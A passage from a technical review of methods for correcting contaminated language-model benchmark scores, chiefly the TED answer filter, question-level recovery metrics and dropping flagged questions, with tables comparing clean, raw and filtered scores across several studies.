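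The near-greedy filter can lower a stronger model's score by more. Olmo 3's Think version gets about 88% on HumanEval. If an uncontaminated model with that accuracy gave correct near-copies of its greedy answer 30% of the time on every question, the filter would lower its score by 5 points. At 60%, it would lower it by 18. Near-copies are probably much rarer than this in long mathematical solutions, so the defence may hold there even for strong models. For HumanEval's short programs, it still needs to be tested on a capable post-trained model, using new problems of similar length and difficulty. Dong and colleagues' tests do not cover that case, because their clean models were weak and their new problems were hard.

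## Tests against models whose clean score is known

Three research groups have run TED on models that they contaminated themselves, so readers can compare the filtered score with both the clean score and the raw score (the accuracy before filtering). TED usually moved the score towards the clean one, closing anywhere from almost none to almost all of the gap. In a few cases, the filtered score was further from the clean score than the raw score was.

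### The original test

Dong and colleagues built ComiEval, a set of 560 tasks. Each task supplies a contaminated model, the benchmark that leaked into it, and 51 answers to every question (the greedy answer and 50 samples). The goal is to estimate what the matching uncontaminated model would score. The contaminated models come from the same training runs as those in DetCon. Combining four models, four mixtures with other training text, three learning rates, two forms of leak (original or reworded) and 20 levels of exposure gives 1,920 possible contaminated models, and the 560 tasks use a random selection of these.

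The lowest learning rate listed, 4 × 10⁻⁸, is probably a misprint, because a model would hardly learn anything at that rate. Dong and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the plots of the paper's extended version, which is much more plausible.

The TED paper presents most results as curves, in which TED reduces the inflation under every setting. It gives no average error for the 560 tasks, but it gives exact figures for one series, in which CodeLlama was trained on HumanEval. CodeLlama's clean score is 0.219.

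| Exposures to the leaked problems | 0 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.219 | 0.257 | 0.553 | 0.846 | 0.930 |
| Duplicate removal only | 0.212 | 0.244 | 0.486 | 0.740 | 0.831 |
| Near-greedy filter only | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.371 | 0.335 | 0.320 |
| Both rules (TED) | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.364 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Share of the inflation that TED removed | – | 42% | 57% | 84% | 87% |

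After 20 exposures, the raw score is too high by 0.711 and the TED score by only 0.089. The near-greedy filter alone removes 86% of the inflation, duplicate removal alone removes 14%, and the two together remove 87%. The combined figure is less than the sum because many of the duplicates are copies of the greedy answer, which the near-greedy filter already discards.

After a single exposure, the two rules lower the score by 0.015 and 0.013 when applied separately but by only 0.016 together, which leaves more than half of the inflation. The remaining error is small because one exposure inflates the score only slightly.

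TED's error is largest in the middle of the series, at seven exposures, where its score is 0.145 too high. After that, TED's score falls while the raw score keeps climbing. Perhaps more and more questions had no samples left and counted as 0. If so, the good result at 20 exposures would be partly due to zeros offsetting scores that were still inflated. The long training may instead have damaged the model and worsened the answers it did not recite. The published figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

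In their abstract, Dong and colleagues write that TED mitigates the improvements from contamination by up to 66.9%. This sounds as if a third of the inflation were left, but the figure is the relative drop in the score itself:

(0.930 − 0.308) / 0.930 = 66.9%.

The share of the inflation removed is

(0.930 − 0.308) / (0.930 − 0.219) = 87%.

So the headline figure understates how well the method worked in this case. It is also a poor measure in general, because a larger drop isn't always a better correction. A perfect adjustment would have produced a relative drop of 76.5%, but giving every model a score of 0 would have produced one of 100%.

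### More capable models and longer answers

In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou and colleagues ran TED as a comparison for their own method, using four models on HumanEval, two on GSM8K and one on GSM-Plus. For three of the HumanEval models, they reused adapters that Dong and colleagues had trained on HumanEval and other code in a ratio of 1 to 1,000. They contaminated the other models themselves, also with low-rank adapters. Every model trained for 20 epochs. They averaged the scores within the first, middle and last thirds, which they call mild, moderate and heavy contamination, so "mild" means up to six or seven exposures.

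Their version of TED does not remove duplicates. This probably matters little, because in the CodeLlama series above, adding duplicate removal to the near-greedy filter never changed the score by more than 0.014. The threshold τ was 2 on HumanEval and 50 on the two mathematics benchmarks. Each of the last three columns gives the raw score followed by the filtered one.

| Benchmark and model | Clean score | Clean model after TED | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
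|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.246 → 0.148 | 0.714 → 0.234 | 0.836 → 0.211 |
| HumanEval, Llama 2 | 0.111 | 0.095 | 0.243 → 0.118 | 0.659 → 0.128 | 0.798 → 0.114 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 0.218 | 0.205 | 0.382 → 0.318 | 0.700 → 0.392 | 0.808 → 0.375 |
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 | 0.329 | 0.306 | 0.474 → 0.397 | 0.879 → 0.257 | 0.947 → 0.176 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 | 0.221 | 0.217 | 0.380 → 0.348 | 0.715 → 0.278 | 0.874 → 0.113 |
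| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.772 → 0.723 | 0.939 → 0.306 | 0.995 → 0.050 |
| GSM-Plus, Llama 2 | 0.151 | 0.152 | 0.274 → 0.262 | 0.683 → 0.305 | 0.752 → 0.143 |

TED works best for Llama 2 on HumanEval, where its score stays within 0.02 of the clean score even when the raw score is close to 0.8. For CodeLlama, TED's score remains 0.10 to 0.17 too high. For Llama 3.1 on HumanEval, it starts 0.07 too high and ends 0.15 too low.

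TED fails worst with Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. Under heavy contamination, it lowers the score from 0.995 to 0.050, when the clean score is 0.719. The raw score is 0.28 too high, but the filtered score is 0.67 too low. The raw score is also closer to the clean score under moderate contamination. In the other 19 of the table's 21 contaminated cases, TED's score is closer.

The main cause seems to be too little variety in the answers. At an accuracy of 0.995, a model gives about one wrong answer in 200 samples, or one for every four questions. Heavily contaminated Llama 2 still gave about six wrong answers per question, so its samples must have varied more. If Llama 3.1's surviving answers were correct at the clean rate, a score of 0.050 would mean that only 7% of the questions (about 92 of 1,319) had any samples left and the rest counted as 0.

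The filter also puts the two models in the wrong order. Llama 3.1 is more than three times as accurate as Llama 2 on GSM8K when both are clean, and its raw score is still higher under heavy contamination. After filtering, Llama 2 scores higher, at 0.113 compared with 0.050. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 is the best of the four clean models, but its TED score under heavy contamination is the third highest.

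GSM-Plus gives a somewhat safer clean score than the older benchmarks because it came out after Llama 2, so the model cannot have seen the altered questions. Under heavy contamination, TED's score of 0.143 is very close to the clean score. But under mild contamination TED removes only 10% of the inflation, and under moderate contamination its score is twice the clean one. A filtered score that starts too high and keeps falling will match the clean score at some point, so the close match under heavy contamination is weak evidence that the filter isolated the model's real ability.

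Averaging over several epochs can hide such a crossing. For moderately contaminated Llama 2 on GSM8K, the averages in the table differ by only 0.057, but Hou and colleagues report a gap of 0.119. They probably computed the gap for each epoch before averaging, so scores above and below the clean one did not cancel. This doesn't explain all their figures, because two of the reported gaps are smaller than the difference between the averages.

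TED's results varied widely under mild contamination, which is probably the closest of the three stages to an ordinary leak. It removed 95% of the score inflation for Llama 2 on HumanEval, 39% for CodeLlama on HumanEval, 20% for Llama 2 on GSM8K and 10% for Llama 2 on GSM-Plus.

### Multiple-choice questions

Chai and colleagues tested TED on MMLU and TruthfulQA with instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3-8B. The leaked questions appeared one, three or five times in the training data. These tests are harder to interpret than the others because the paper gives neither TED's threshold nor the number of samples, and TED's rules do not suit one-letter answers. The table again gives the raw score followed by the filtered one, here for the leaked questions in their original wording.

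| Benchmark and model | Clean score | 1 exposure | 3 exposures | 5 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 0.287 | 0.890 → 0.785 | 0.976 → 0.535 | 0.995 → 0.086 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.555 | 0.866 → 0.789 | 0.976 → 0.880 | 1.000 → 0.191 |
| TruthfulQA, LLaMA-3 | 0.474 | 0.900 → 0.886 | 0.986 → 0.966 | 0.995 → 0.866 |
| MMLU, Mistral | 0.451 | 0.617 → 0.404 | 0.892 → 0.224 | 0.995 → 0.074 |
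| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 0.670 | 0.775 → 0.742 | 0.905 → 0.837 | 0.981 → 0.870 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3 | 0.576 | 0.734 → 0.727 | 0.921 → 0.864 | 0.992 → 0.794 |

TED's score is closer to the clean score than the raw score is in all 18 cases, but it is within 0.1 of the clean score in only two, and the median error is about 0.24. With three exposures, TED lowers LLaMA-3's score on TruthfulQA only from 0.986 to 0.966, although the clean score is 0.474. With five, it lowers Mistral's to 0.086, below the clean score of 0.287. Qwen2.5's TED score is 0.325 too high with three exposures and 0.364 too low with five.

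After five exposures, all three models have raw scores of at least 0.995 on the leaked TruthfulQA questions. The TED scores rank LLaMA-3 (0.866) far above Qwen2.5 (0.191), although the clean Qwen2.5 is the better of the two. The difference may come from how much each model writes besides the answer letter, or from how varied its wording is, but this is a guess without more detail on how TED handled the responses.

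The results for Mistral after five exposures show how much depends on whether the test wording matches the leaked wording:

| TruthfulQA questions | Clean score | Raw score | TED score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked, original wording | 0.287 | 0.995 | 0.086 |
| Leaked, reworded for the test | 0.249 | 1.000 | 0.244 |
| Same benchmark, not leaked | 0.269 | 0.885 | 0.712 |

The same model and filter produce one score that is much too low, one that is almost exactly right, and one that is much too high. Presumably the model repeats memorised answers less often when the wording is unfamiliar, so the filter removes fewer of its samples. On the questions that did not leak, the model has no particular answer to repeat, but it has learned what sort of answer scores well on the benchmark. TED therefore removes few samples there, and most of the inflation remains.

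Filtering can even raise a score. On MMLU questions that had not leaked, Qwen2.5's clean score was 0.673. After five exposures, its raw score was 0.740 and its TED score was 0.886. The near-greedy filter raises the score of a question whose greedy answer is wrong, but a 15-point rise across a benchmark is surprisingly large, and Chai and colleagues do not explain it.

Another, smaller test used LLaMA-3 on HumanEval. Without correction, the score was off by 0.13, 0.23 and 0.36 after one, three and five exposures. With TED, it was off by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20. The filter again helped, but it removed less than half of the error at every exposure level.

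### What TED costs an uncontaminated test

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, TED lowered the clean models' HumanEval scores by 0.013 to 0.023. The scores were low to begin with, so Llama 2's loss of 0.016 was 14% of its original score. On GSM8K the losses were 0.004 and 0.015, and on GSM-Plus the score rose by 0.001.

The clean Llama 3.1 model solved 72% of the GSM8K questions, so it was much stronger than the models in the original test. The filter discarded every sample within 50 edits of the greedy answer, yet it lowered the model's score by only 0.015. This is encouraging because it shows that a fairly capable model can vary its wording enough to pass a strict filter when its answers are about 100 tokens long. This was a base model, though, and post-training might reduce the variety.

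Chai and colleagues measure a different loss, the change TED makes to scores that should need no correction. They run a model contaminated with MMLU on TruthfulQA, with and without TED, and then run a model contaminated with TruthfulQA on MMLU in the same way. Any change in the score counts against the method.

| Model, after 3 exposures | Change on TruthfulQA | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.028 | 0.030 |
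| Qwen2.5 | 0.110 | 0.022 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.012 | 0.035 |

A change of 0.110 could alter a ranking, since the clean scores of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3 on leaked TruthfulQA questions differ by only 0.081. The formula for these figures takes absolute values, so they do not show whether scores rose or fell, although Chai and colleagues call them drops.

### Why one filter errs in both directions

Whether TED recognises a recited answer depends on the threshold and the length of the answer. Suppose that a model reciting a memorised text changes each token with a probability of 2% and then carries on reciting. A threshold of τ = 2 misses every recitation with three or more changes:

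| Length of the memorised answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitations that pass the filter | 0.7% | 32% | 76% |

The filter catches almost every recitation of a one-line program but misses a third of the recitations of a typical GSM8K solution. Any recitation it misses keeps the score too high. A threshold of 50 would catch almost all recitations, but would also remove some new solutions.

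The number of answers left after filtering depends on how many times the model was exposed to the test. After a few exposures, its answers are often better than the clean model's but still varied enough for TED to keep, so the filtered score is too high. With more exposures, the model recites more often, until TED removes every sample for many questions. If those questions count as 0, the benchmark score falls below the clean model's.

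Questions reach these stages at different times, so a benchmark score can be about right even when the scores on many questions are too high and those on others are 0. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou et al.) compared scores question by question and found that TED was barely better than no correction.

Capable models lose more when filtering leaves a question with no samples. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 loses an average of 0.719 on each such question, while Llama 2 loses only 0.221 because the clean Llama 2 would usually have got it wrong. Llama 3.1 also seems to memorise more completely in the same number of epochs. Both effects lower its filtered score relative to a weaker model's, which explains how the two could swap ranks.

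### Choosing the threshold without a clean score

Hou and colleagues could search for the best τ on the mathematics benchmarks only because they knew the clean scores. An evaluator would not know the clean score of an unfamiliar model, so TED would probably perform less well there than it did on GSM8K and GSM-Plus.

The search still found no threshold that worked in every case. With τ = 50, Llama 2's score on GSM8K was 0.127 too high under mild contamination and 0.108 too low under heavy contamination. A higher threshold would probably have lowered both scores, improving the first and worsening the second, and a lower one would have done the opposite. The best threshold therefore depends on how often the model saw the test questions, which an outside evaluator does not know.

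Borrowing τ from a deliberately contaminated model assumes that the two models memorise at about the same rate and had about the same exposure to the test. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were trained for the same number of epochs, but using one threshold for both left one model's score 0.11 too low and the other's 0.67 too low. A borrowed τ is probably safest when the leak was light, but then there is less inflation to correct.

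A raw score close to 1 on an old benchmark is only a partial clue, because it could mean either heavy contamination or that the model is good at the task. The number of samples left after filtering is more useful and doesn't require a clean score. If an evaluator had reported that most GSM8K questions had no samples left, readers would not have taken 0.050 as an estimate of Llama 3.1's ability. Having many samples left is weaker evidence that the filtered score is reliable, because a model that words a memorised method in many different ways will also have many left.

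### Small models and staged leaks

All of these tests simulate leaks by fine-tuning open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Simulated leaks may be easier to correct for than real ones. Dong et al. and Hou et al. trained only low-rank adapters. None of the models writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, so these tests don't show how TED would behave on a current frontier model.

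The clean scores are also less certain than they appear in the tables. In the extended version of their paper, Dong and colleagues ran the stricter form of CDD, which requires more than 20% exact copies, on the original CodeLlama. It flagged 12 of the 164 HumanEval problems, or 7%. Either the detector raised false alarms, perhaps on short programs with one obvious solution, or the supposedly clean model had been trained on some of the test. If it had, its true clean score would be below 0.219, and TED would have left more inflation in place than the figures show. Hou and colleagues assume that their original models were not trained on HumanEval because the developers used it as a benchmark, which is a weak reason. If Llama 3.1 had been trained on part of GSM8K, its score of 0.719 would also be somewhat inflated, though hardly by enough to make 0.050 a reasonable estimate.

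Each group also had an interest in the outcome. Dong and colleagues were testing their own method, TED, while the two later groups were comparing it with methods of their own. The later groups had less reason to look for TED's best settings, although Hou and colleagues did tune τ. A fairer test, which none of the three groups ran, would fix the threshold, the text clean-up and the treatment of empty questions in advance, and then apply them to models whose exposure the evaluator does not know.

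## Checking recovery question by question

Dong and colleagues and the two groups that later tested TED judged it mainly by average scores. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou and colleagues call the distance between the adjusted average and the clean one the gap of aggregate performance (G-AP):

G-AP = |average adjusted score of the contaminated model − average score of the clean model|

The gap can be zero even when the score on every question is wrong, because it compares only averages. Suppose a clean model solves every question with probability 0.5. After the adjustment, the contaminated model solves half of the questions with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Both models average 0.5, so the gap is zero, but the solve probability for each question is off by 0.3. The same happens whenever an adjustment leaves half of the questions too high by some δ and the other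 half too low by the same δ.

Real models show this kind of cancellation too. The best evidence comes from model compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flips balance because models give their wrong answers lower probability than their right ones, so the wrong ones change more easily. In one compressed version of Llama 2, 13% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5% of the right ones.

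In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 of them, but the median share of flipped answers in these ties was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. Singh warns that an exact tie is more likely by chance with so few questions.

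### Measuring the gap on each question

Hou and colleagues propose an alternative that starts with each question's solve probability, which they estimate by drawing 50 samples at temperature 0.7 and taking the share that is correct. A single sample is much less reliable. When they sampled the same clean Llama 2 twice, the two results for a question differed by 0.190 on average with one sample each time and by 0.041 with fifty.

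For each question q, they subtract the clean model's solve probability from the contaminated model's solve probability after the adjustment. They then average the absolute values of these differences over all N questions:

Δ(q) = p_adjusted(q) − p_clean(q)

A-PPG = (1/N) · Σ |Δ(q)|

A-PPG stands for aggregate of per-question probability gaps. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, every gap is 0.3, so A-PPG is 0.3 even though G-AP is 0.

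The measure also splits neatly into two parts. Let U be the contribution of the questions that are still too high (under-suppression) and O the contribution of those that are now too low (over-suppression), each divided by N. Then

A-PPG = U + O, but the gap between the averages = |U − O|.

With exact probabilities, A-PPG is zero only if the result on every question matches the clean model's. Even a perfect adjustment would score about 0.04 with 50 samples, because taking absolute values makes sampling noise in either direction count as error.

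### Why the questions need grouping

A-PPG can give a useless method a good score when the clean model is weak. The clean Llama 2 solved GSM8K questions on about 22% of its attempts and failed all 50 attempts on nearly a quarter of them. A method that made the contaminated model fail every question would match the clean model exactly on those questions and closely on many others. Its A-PPG would equal the clean model's average score, 0.219. Leaving the contaminated model alone gives 0.379, which is a worse score.

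Hou and colleagues close the loophole by sorting the questions into 50 groups by the clean model's solve probability (0 to 0.02, 0.02 to 0.04, and so on). They average the absolute gaps within each group, then average those results across the non-empty groups. They call the result SA-PPG, where the S stands for stratified.

For example, suppose a clean model never solves eight questions and solves two others 90% of the time. A method that fails every question gets an A-PPG of (8 × 0 + 2 × 0.9)/10 = 0.18. SA-PPG counts the eight hard questions as one group and the two easy ones as another, so it is (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45. On the real GSM8K data, failing every question scores 0.490, the worst of any method compared.

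Grouping has its own drawbacks. The other 49 groups share about 1,000 GSM8K questions, or about 20 each, and the upper groups are probably smaller because the clean model is weak. A question in a group of five counts about 60 times as much as one the clean model never solves. SA-PPG also gives more weight to questions with middling solve probabilities, where sampling noise is greatest. A rough binomial calculation suggests that a perfect adjustment would score about 0.06.

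### TED and LNE-Blocking on the new measure

The main comparison uses the Llama 2 model trained for five epochs on half of GSM8K's test questions. Besides TED, Hou and colleagues tested LNE-Blocking, which forbids the model's most likely token in the first few steps of an answer. They also tested shortcut neuron patching, which changes the activity of neurons thought to carry memorised shortcuts (*Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, 2025).

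| Method | G-AP | Under-suppression | Over-suppression | A-PPG | SA-PPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.3192 | 0.3518 | 0.0275 | 0.3793 | 0.3261 |
| TED | 0.2813 | 0.3198 | 0.0338 | 0.3536 | 0.3250 |
| LNE-Blocking | 0.0235 | 0.1043 | 0.0836 | 0.1879 | 0.2932 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 0.1812 | 0.2088 | 0.0311 | 0.2399 | 0.2476 |

G-AP here uses one sample per question and the other columns use fifty, so G-AP is not exactly the difference between the two suppression columns.

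LNE-Blocking leaves scores on some questions considerably inflated and pushes others below the clean model's. These errors nearly cancel in G-AP, so the method looks almost perfect by that measure, but its SA-PPG is only 10% lower than with no intervention.

Cancellation explains only part of this reversal. LNE-Blocking halves A-PPG, a measure that already rules out cancellation, so the grouping must explain why it barely seems to help on SA-PPG. A leak can add little to questions that the clean model nearly always solves, so doing nothing is almost right for them, while blocking can do a lot of damage. SA-PPG gives these questions far more weight than the benchmark does. Someone who wants every GSM8K question to count equally could reasonably prefer A-PPG, on which LNE-Blocking beats both TED and shortcut neuron patching.

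Tuning is another reason to discount the figure of 0.0235. LNE-Blocking limits how many tokens it may block, and in the original paper Hou and colleagues chose that limit on Llama 2, separately for each task. For arithmetic, the gap between averages was 0.148 with a limit of 1, 0.085 with 4 and 0.053 with 7, and they used 7. If they kept that limit in the new comparison, they had already tuned LNE-Blocking to produce a small average gap on the same model and benchmark.

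TED does badly on every measure. It removes about 9% of the under-suppression and slightly increases the over-suppression. Its average is still 0.28 too high, so the average alone is enough to show that recovery failed. This result is broadly in line with the earlier test on mildly contaminated Llama 2, where TED removed 20% of the inflation on GSM8K.

Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models, Gemma-4-E2B and Pythia-12B. They also ran all three models with a different leak, in which another language model reworded the leaked questions but kept the numbers and answers. The evaluation always used the original wording. The table shows SA-PPG.

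| Leaked wording | Model | No intervention | TED | LNE-Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | 0.3261 | 0.3250 | 0.2932 |
| Original | Gemma | 0.3147 | 0.3049 | 0.3061 |
| Original | Pythia | 0.2131 | 0.1950 | 0.2079 |
| Reworded | Llama 2 | 0.2549 | 0.2524 | 0.3046 |
| Reworded | Gemma | 0.2205 | 0.2143 | 0.2703 |
| Reworded | Pythia | 0.1907 | 0.1903 | 0.2171 |

TED does better than no intervention in all six settings, but by at most 0.018. It beats LNE-Blocking in five of them, mostly because it changes so little. When the leaked questions were reworded, LNE-Blocking does worse than no intervention on all three models.

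### How much weight the comparison can bear

Hou and colleagues describe TED as a filter for answers close to the greedy one, but they do not give its threshold or mention duplicate removal, so it is unclear which version they tested. A threshold of 2, instead of the 50 that some of the same researchers had earlier used for GSM8K, could explain the weak result. It is also unclear how they scored questions whose samples were all filtered out.

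Per-question measures also penalise any method that leaves few samples. Suppose the clean model solves a question half of the time, and each answer that survives TED has the same chance of being correct. If only one answer survives, the question scores 0 or 1, so the gap is 0.5. With five survivors, the expected gap is still 0.19. These random errors largely cancel in an average over 1,319 questions, but A-PPG and SA-PPG count them in full, alongside the systematic errors that the measures were designed to expose. Random error cannot be the main reason for TED's poor result here, because its average was also far too high, but it could matter with a stricter threshold.

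The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, because the same paper introduces their new method, RailCap. RailCap limits the model's tendency to return to its greedy answer and has the lowest SA-PPG in all six settings. But the first two authors also created LNE-Blocking, so the criticism falls mainly on their own earlier work.

SA-PPG also needs a clean model, so it can test an adjustment on a staged leak but cannot check the adjusted score of a released model. Even on a staged leak, some of the gaps may come from the contaminated model's extra round of training.

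### The same argument for rewritten benchmarks

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already made the argument about averages for a different remedy, rewriting the leaked questions. In its example, a clean model answers the first and second questions of a five-question benchmark correctly. After the questions are leaked and rewritten, the contaminated model answers the fourth and fifth correctly. Both models score 40% even though they succeed on different questions.

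They replace the comparison of averages with two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same mark before and after the rewrite.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same mark before and after training on the original benchmark.

Sun and colleagues tested 20 rewriting methods on five benchmarks. They started with 14 models and dropped four that contamination detectors had flagged, leaving ten with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The MMLU results are averaged over these ten models and come from a "mild" leak, in which the models were trained on the questions mixed with 20,000 other examples.

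| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Rewording, added context, extra and reordered options | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Small changes to the questions barely changed the effect of the leak, and large ones effectively created a different test. For example, one rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" limited the question to the United States, which made the benchmark's answer wrong. No method that kept a question's meaning was significantly more resistant than the original wording on all five benchmarks, and none of the 20 methods combined high fidelity with high resistance.

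The two papers agree that matching averages can hide errors on individual questions, but they measure those errors differently. Sun and colleagues give each question a single right-or-wrong mark, so a tiny change in the model can flip it. Their measures also have a loophole similar to the one in A-PPG. A rewrite that nobody could solve would have a resistance of 1 and, for a clean model with 22% accuracy, a fidelity of 0.78. For graded scores, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the share of matching marks with a correlation. That would not suit solve probabilities, because the correlation would stay at 1 even if a leak raised every question's probability by 0.2.

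Testing fidelity separately would be useful for TED. An evaluator could filter a clean model's answers and compare each question's score before and after. This would show whether the filter raises some questions' scores and lowers others without changing the average. SA-PPG does not isolate this effect because it is computed only on the contaminated model after filtering.

### When a correct average is enough

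Many uses of a benchmark require only the average score. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might be enough when the benchmark closely matches the work the model will do. A ranking doesn't even require correct averages, because it stays the same if every model's score is too high by the same amount.

Shared inflation of this kind may be common. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on reworded versions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The comparison could detect strong contamination. When they added models fine-tuned on GSM8K's test questions, one fell 17 places on the reworded version.

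In a simulation, Xiao and Cheng inflated the scores of half of the models on half of the questions. The ranking changed noticeably only when the inflation reached about 0.16. Among the public models, they found 3 cases out of 188 in which both reworded and newly written questions indicated that one model had gained more than its peers. The largest of these was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, with an estimated advantage of 0.164 on the reworded questions.

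Most of these models were from 2023 and 2024, and the method misses a model that has also trained on rewordings. A correlation across 47 models of very different ability is also little help in comparing two models of similar ability. Still, if contamination is shared, the raw scores already rank the models correctly, and an adjustment can only make the ranking worse. TED made the ranking worse on GSM8K when it placed heavily contaminated Llama 2 above Llama 3.1.

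An average that is right only because errors cancel is a poor basis for comparing models that have seen different shares of the benchmark. Suppose a method scores leaked questions 0.1 too high and the others 0.1 too low. If half of the benchmark leaked, the average is exactly right. If 10% leaked, it is 0.08 too low, and if 90% leaked, it is 0.08 too high. Between two equally capable models with those last two levels of leakage, the more contaminated one would score 0.16 higher. A researcher who tested the method only on half-leaked benchmarks, as in the Llama 2 experiment, would see no problem in the averages.

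An accurate average can also mislead readers who want to know which subjects a model is good at, because errors that cancel across MMLU may not cancel within each subject. If mainly the law questions had leaked, the same method could give the right overall score while overestimating the model's ability in law and underestimating it in physics.

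## Leaving out suspected questions instead of suspected answers

An evaluator who knew exactly which questions had leaked could drop them and report accuracy on the rest, without filtering any answers. This method is older and more common than TED, but in practice the evaluator has to rely on a detector that makes mistakes.

OpenAI left out suspected questions when it evaluated GPT-3 in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues made a clean subset of each benchmark by removing every question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data. They then compared the model's score on the clean subset with its score on the full benchmark. A small difference suggested that the overlap had little effect on the score.

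Singh and colleagues later named this difference the estimated performance gain (EPG), as part of a 2024 method called ConTAM:

EPG = score on all questions − score on unflagged questions

A model that scores 0.70 on the whole benchmark and 0.65 on the unflagged questions has an EPG of 0.05. Because the full score is a weighted average of the two groups, the same quantity can be written as

EPG = share flagged × (accuracy on flagged questions − accuracy on unflagged questions).

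So the gain can be small either because the detector flagged few questions or because the model does no better on the flagged ones.

### An estimate for MMLU

In March 2026, Reddy and Karmakar applied this idea to MMLU. They took nine questions from each of the 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening of each question. They flagged a question if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word runs and also the exact text of the correct answer. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The estimated gains for the four subject areas range from 0.030 to 0.054:

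| Subject area | Flagged | Reported accuracy | Estimated gain | Accuracy on flagged questions that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 10.3% | 0.72 | 0.030 | 98% |
| Professional | 12.7% | 0.78 | 0.040 | 105% |
| STEM | 18.1% | 0.74 | 0.054 | 98% |
| Social sciences | 12.1% | 0.76 | 0.037 | 103% |

The last column follows from the other three by the definition of EPG, and two of its values are impossible. For the professional subjects, even a perfect score on every flagged question would give a gain of only 0.032. These errors arise because Reddy and Karmakar multiplied the reported accuracy by the share flagged and by a fixed 0.4, instead of comparing scores on flagged and unflagged questions. This amounts to assuming a gap of about 30 points between the two groups. The flagging rates were measured, but the gains are not evidence of how much the leak helped.

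The share of questions flagged also depends heavily on the detector. For the same 513 questions, Reddy and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or one word of the question and asked six models to fill it in. This test flagged 72.5% of the questions on average. A web search can miss leaked questions, as they point out, and finding a page does not prove that a model trained on it. But the fill-in test probably flags too many, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Dropping the flagged questions would leave about 442 questions under the web search and 141 under the fill-in test.

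### What imperfect flags leave behind

Chai and colleagues derive a formula for the score after such a filter. Let α be the share of the benchmark that leaked, C the model's accuracy on unleaked questions and L its accuracy on leaked ones. The detector misses a share FNR (the false-negative rate) of the leaked questions and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of the others. The expected score on the questions that remain is then approximately

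[(1 − α)(1 − FPR) · C + α · FNR · L] / [(1 − α)(1 − FPR) + α · FNR].

The denominator is the share of the benchmark that survives, and the numerator is the share that survives and gets a correct answer.

On an MMLU model that they had contaminated themselves, Min-k% Prob missed about 14% of the leaked questions when it wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Suppose that C is 0.5 and L is 0.9, and that half of a 1,000-question benchmark leaked. The filter keeps 450 of the 500 clean questions and 70 of the 500 leaked ones. The model gets 225 and 63 of these right, so it scores 288/520, or 0.55. The same calculation for other amounts of leakage gives:

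| Share leaked | Score without a filter | Score after dropping flagged questions | Questions left | Leaked share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 82% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 52% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 22% | 58% |

Chai and colleagues, who propose a method of their own, conclude that filtering questions cannot remove the inflation once contamination is substantial. That is strictly true, but an error of 0.05 when half of the benchmark has leaked is fairly small. By comparison, TED's median error in their own multiple-choice tests was about 0.24. The filter fails badly only when most of the benchmark has leaked, because then the few leaked questions it misses outnumber the clean ones it keeps.

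The bigger weakness is the detector's assumed accuracy. The 14% miss rate comes from a staged leak, and the same detector was right only 56% of the time on the naturally leaked problems that Mathis collected. If it missed 80% of the leaked questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, removing the flagged questions would lower the score for a half-leaked benchmark only from 0.70 to 0.69. Using CDD as the detector would work no better wherever its flags are close to chance.

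If the evaluator knew both error rates, they could correct for them. The share of questions flagged gives the amount of leakage:

α = (share flagged − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the half-leaked example, the detector flags 48% of the questions, so α = 0.38/0.76 = 0.5. The model scores 0.86 on the flagged questions and 0.55 on the others. Each score is a weighted average of C and L with known weights, and solving the two equations gives C = 0.5. However, the detector's error rates are known only for staged leaks and may be quite different for real ones.

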